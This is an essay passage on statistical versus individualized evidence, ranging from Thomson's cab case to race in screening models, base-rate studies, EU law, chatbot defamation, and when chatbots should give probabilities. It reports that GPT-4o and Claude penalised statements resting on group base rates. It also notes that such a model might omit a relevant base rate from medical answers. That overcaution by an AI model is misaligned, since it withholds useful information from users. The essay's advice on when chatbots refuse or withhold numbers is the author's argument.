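In 1977, the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, only 499 of whom had paid. There were no tickets, and nobody can say whether one particular spectator paid or climbed over the fence. The organizers sue him for the price of admission. The chance that he did not pay is 50.1%, and a civil court normally requires only that a claim be more likely true than false. Cohen still thought it "manifestly unjust" for the spectator to lose. Most later writers agree, according to *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Specification*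 (Schauer, 2021). They also object to verdicts based on much higher probabilities. In a criminal version of the case, 99 of 100 prisoners attack a guard, and few philosophers would convict a prisoner picked at random.

Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, tries to explain what statistical evidence lacks. In one example, a cab causes an accident at night, and six of every ten cabs in town belong to the Red Cab company, so the probability that a Red Cab was responsible is 60%. Thomson thinks people want individualized evidence, which has a causal link to what happened. If a witness says the cab looked red, the cab's color would explain what he saw. If Red Cab's drivers had got drunk at a company party that evening, the party would explain the accident. The number of red cabs in town has no such link to the accident.

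Thomson accepts that a witness can be less reliable than a statistic. But she thinks individualized evidence offers a kind of guarantee, so a jury that relies on it isn't right merely by luck. She compares a jury that relies only on statistics with Alfred, who knows that Bert holds 5 of the 100 tickets in a lottery. Alfred can be 95% sure that Bert will lose, but he shouldn't tell Bert "I know you will lose", because Bert might then throw his tickets away.

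By this standard, the detector's flag on Owen's essay is individualized evidence, since something in the text caused it. The share of machine-written essays at his school is not individualized evidence, but Bayes' rule requires both. Thomson's argument permits using both, because she objects to verdicts and claims of knowledge but allows weaker statements such as "It is highly probable." A chatbot that gives the teacher a probability has not reached a verdict on Owen, though the teacher may reach one herself if she treats the probability as a certainty.

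### What ignoring the rate costs

Schauer thinks the rodeo case misdescribes what courts do. A court asks whether the defendant committed a particular act, and the chance that A made any particular one of the 501 illegal entries is only 1 in 1,000. This makes the rodeo case less puzzling, but Schauer acknowledges that it doesn't help with the cab case, where everyone knows which accident is at issue.

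He also questions whether courts should insist on proof of a particular act. Suppose four women each accuse John of sexual assault, and each accusation is 80% likely to be true. If proof of guilt requires more than 90%, a court would acquit him of all four. But if the accusations are independent, the chance that at least one is true is 1 − 0.2⁴, or 99.84% (Schauer's article misprints it as 99.984%). This result depends heavily on independence, and a chatbot that hears about four accusations from one user usually can't tell whether the accusers influenced each other.

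Refusing to use statistics can also wrong the person who was harmed. Ross, in *Justice in Epistemic Gaps*, describes workers who developed mesothelioma, an often fatal disease, after several employers had negligently exposed them to asbestos. A popular medical theory held that a single fibre could cause the disease, so no worker could prove which employer's fibre had made him ill, and under the usual rules every employer would have escaped liability. British courts eventually made exceptions. Ross argues that a ban on bare statistics would decide every such case for the defendant. Papineau (2021), in *The disvalue of knowledge*, goes further, arguing that a concern with knowledge distorts how criminal courts use statistical evidence.

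In medicine, a model that ignores a group's rate may harm members of that group. Advanced breast cancer is about twice as common in Black women as in white women in the United States. In *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction model*, Kerlikowske, Chen and colleagues (2025) removed race and ethnicity from a model that helps doctors decide how often to screen women. They used records of 931,186 women aged 40 to 74. The table covers women who had a mammogram every year.

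| | Race in the model | Race left out |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers predicted per 100 that occurred, Black women | 100 | 61 |
| Cancers predicted per 100 that occurred, Asian women | 100 | 128 |
| Black women with advanced cancer rated at intermediate or high risk | 75.3% | 47.5% |
| Asian women with advanced cancer rated at intermediate or high risk | 6.1% | 16.7% |
| All Black women rated at intermediate or high risk | 58.5% | 24.1% |

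Without race, the model missed many of the Black women who most needed extra screening. The last row shows the downside of including race, because most women whom the model rates at higher risk never develop advanced cancer, and extra screening leads to false alarms and needless biopsies. The figures of 100 are less impressive than they look, because a model with a separate term for each group will usually match the group totals in the data used to fit it.

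*Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* reports a similar result for another algorithm. Black participants made up 74.4% of the higher-risk half when the algorithm used race and 66.1% when it did not. This was partly because underreporting of family history differed between racial groups.

Other medical models lost little or no accuracy when researchers removed race. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* describes a calculator that predicted whether a woman could give birth vaginally after a caesarean. It gave Black and Hispanic women a 15% to 18% lower chance of success than white women. A 2021 version replaced race with clinical facts such as chronic high blood pressure and performed equally well. So a group rate sometimes stands in for facts a doctor could record directly, and a chatbot should ask for those facts before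 relying on the rate.

The medical cases differ from the rodeo case in who benefits. A woman whose doctor uses her group's rate may get a scan that saves her life, while A would have to pay because of what other spectators did. This is a better reason to treat the cases differently than any difference in the quality of the statistics.

### Condemning a judgment one also makes

Many people object to group rates in other people's reasoning but use them in their own. Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji (2018), in *People Make the Same Bayesian Judgment They Criticize in Others*, told 199 Americans that a man and a woman had each performed surgery. Some nurses perform minor surgery, and most doctors in the United States are men, so the man is slightly more likely to be a doctor. Only 7% of participants agreed, and 93% said the two were equally likely. Participants then rated a statement by "person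 X" that the man was more likely, giving it an average of 2.1 for fairness and 2.3 for accuracy on scales from 1 to 7.

In another study, participants could share 30 cents with person X. They gave him an average of 4 cents if he had favoured the man and 10 cents if he had called the chances equal. Disapproval was much weaker for other jobs. Ratings of person X were close to neutral when the question was whether a man or a woman who had carved up a pig was more likely to be a butcher.

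To see what people do themselves, the researchers described a doctor and a nurse, one a man and the other a woman, without saying which was which. Participants estimated the chance that one of the two was the doctor, then estimated it again after learning that this person had performed surgery. They also estimated how many doctors and nurses perform surgery, so the researchers could calculate what the second estimate should have been under Bayes' rule.

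| Average chance of being the doctor | Man | Woman |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning about the surgery | 68.7% | 29.6% |
| After learning about it | 86.4% | 78.0% |
| What Bayes' rule required | 87.7% | 72.2% |

In the last study, the same 348 people did both tasks. They first estimated the chance that someone who had spoken to air traffic control was a pilot, and on average gave 89.7% for a man and 67.8% for a woman. After some unrelated questions, 79% of them said that a man and a woman who had both performed surgery were equally likely to be doctors, and on average they rated person X below the midpoint. Even those who gave him the lowest possible ratings had said the man was more likely to be a pilot.

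This may not be hypocrisy, because both a sexist and a statistician could say what person X said, and participants may have thought a sexist was more likely to say it, as Cao and colleagues point out. Participants still disapproved when the claim included a number ("8 percentage points more likely"). A chatbot that uses a group rate should therefore say where the rate comes from and why it is relevant, though these studies did not test whether that helps.

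Vitali and Banaji gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet the same two tasks, with 840 sessions for each model. People's median ratings of person X were between 3 and 4, while GPT-4o's were 2 and Claude's were 1. Claude gave the lowest possible rating for fairness every time. In a version with imaginary money, Claude typically gave person X nothing if he had favoured the man and 15 cents if he had not, while GPT-4o gave him about 15 cents either way.

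These ratings are weaker evidence of hypocrisy in the models than they appear. The models usually assumed that nurses never perform surgery. If so, the man and the woman were both certainly doctors, and person X was wrong to think the man more likely to be one. But the models also rated the statement about butchers unfavourably, even though carving up a pig doesn't prove that someone is a butcher. They seem to have learned to rate such statements unfavourably in general. Both models are old, but a model with this tendency might leave a relevant base rate out of a medical answer because it resembles a stereotype.

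### What the law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organizations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data. If a school records that "Owen cheated" and he wrote the essay himself, the record is inaccurate. The school could instead record that "the detector flagged this essay, and about 83% of flagged essays are machine-written if 5% of all essays are", which would be accurate whether or not he cheated.

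The GDPR also gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. In 2023, the EU's highest court applied this to SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculated the probability that people would repay loans. The court held that producing the probability can itself count as such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A company therefore can't always avoid the rule by supplying only a probability and leaving the decision to someone who nearly always follows it.

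The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that assess someone's risk of committing a crime based solely on profiling or on personality traits and characteristics. WilmerHale's *Prohibited AI Practices* (2024) explains that the ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment already based on "objective and verifiable facts" linked to a crime. The law firm Freshfields describes the aim as judging people on their actual behaviour, which is close to Thomson's demand for individualized evidence.

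According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the Act's ban on crime-prediction systems applies only when several conditions all hold, and the Act classifies some other such systems as high-risk instead. A police officer would probably break the rule by asking a system to use a man's nationality, debts and type of car to predict whether he will commit burglary, but probably not by asking it to help assess a suspect whom a camera had filmed at the scene.

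### Does a hedge protect the speaker?

Defamation law covers false statements that damage someone's reputation, and adding "probably" does not always make a statement safe. In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), the US Supreme Court said that "In my opinion Jones is a liar" can do as much damage as "Jones is a liar." English courts distinguish between saying that someone is guilty, that there are reasonable grounds to suspect him, and that there are grounds to investigate. A hedge can reduce what the speaker has to prove, but he may still have to prove that the suspicion was reasonable.

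Warnings helped OpenAI win a case in a Georgia court in May 2025, brought by Mark Walters, an American radio host. A journalist using ChatGPT had received a false claim that a lawsuit accused Walters of embezzling money. The court ruled against Walters partly because the journalist had also received a warning that ChatGPT could not open the document he was asking about, and because he soon found out that the claim was false. The court also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault or that the claim had harmed him. The case is therefore weak support for general disclaimers, especially when the reader believes the claim and passes it on.

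Another case concerns what the developer knew. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses the conservative activist Robby Starbuck's suit against Google over statements that its AI tools generated about him. American public figures must prove "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. Calvert calls Starbuck's theory for proving actual malice "sensational". A notice that a chatbot can make mistakes seems a poor defence if the company knows that the chatbot keeps repeating a false accusation.

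### What developers tell their models

Anthropic's constitution, which it published in January 2026 and uses to train its Claude models, says Claude should express neither more nor less confidence than it has. It lists privacy among the values Claude should weigh, and it says unhelpful answers have downsides too. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for model behaviour, told models not to give out private or sensitive information about people, even if it was available online, but gave models more freedom when discussing public figures.

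The Model Spec also ranked possible answers from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This ranking works for a question about a capital city but gives little guidance for Marta, because her 58% chance of disease could be the best available estimate whether or not she turns out to be ill. It also leaves out who a mistake would hurt, which is Owen when the answer is about him and mainly the person asking when it is about a capital.

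### Refusing, giving the rate or finding out more

Thomson compares what a listener loses by relying on a false claim with what he loses by failing to rely on a true one. The more the first loss exceeds the second, the surer the speaker must be. The table lists three familiar cases and an invented one.

| Who asks | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of saying nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Marta, about her own illness | A needless blood test | A disease that goes untreated |
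| The teacher, about Owen | Owen's punishment for his own work | A cheat who goes unnoticed, or a teacher who trusts the flag alone |
| Nina, about Daniel | An unfair accusation | Nina's suspicion, true or false, stays as it was |
| A woman whose former partner has choked her | Precautions she did not need | Serious injury or death |

Owen and Daniel are not in the conversation and can't correct what the chatbot has been told about them. That is a reason for the chatbot to be more cautious about giving a number, but not to refuse to discuss the question.

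Refusing makes sense when the request gives the chatbot nothing to reason from, as when a user sends a photo of a stranger and asks whether he is a thief. In other cases, refusing has a serious flaw because the user can't tell whether the chatbot has no evidence or is withholding alarming evidence. She may then turn to a worse source, as Owen's teacher might by relying on a detector's "93% AI" label. But other sources aren't always worse, since people in Bean's trial named relevant conditions more often without the chatbots.

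Giving only the group rate is more informative, and other people can check the rate. This suits Marta, who wants the rate for her own benefit, and the psychiatrist deciding whether to discharge Mr. Jones, since no further test will show what he is going to do and the decision can't wait. It would not suit Nina, because even if a survey found that 30% of people had lied to a partner about working late (an invented figure), that would not be information about Daniel's messages, and she might mistake the figure for a 30% chance that he lied this time.

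The safest answer for the person under discussion is to say what evidence would settle the matter, because this directs the user to facts about that person. Owen can show his drafts, and Nina can ask Daniel. This answer is not enough on its own when the evidence would come too late or be dangerous to collect. For example, the woman whose former partner choked her should not have to test whether he will do it again.

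A model should therefore withhold a number if it has no record of outcomes in similar cases, or if it has only a group rate and a mistake would mainly hurt someone outside the conversation. It can still answer the rest of the question. A chatbot can tell the woman that choking is a recognized warning sign of more serious violence and help her contact a domestic violence service today, without estimating the chance that this man will kill her.
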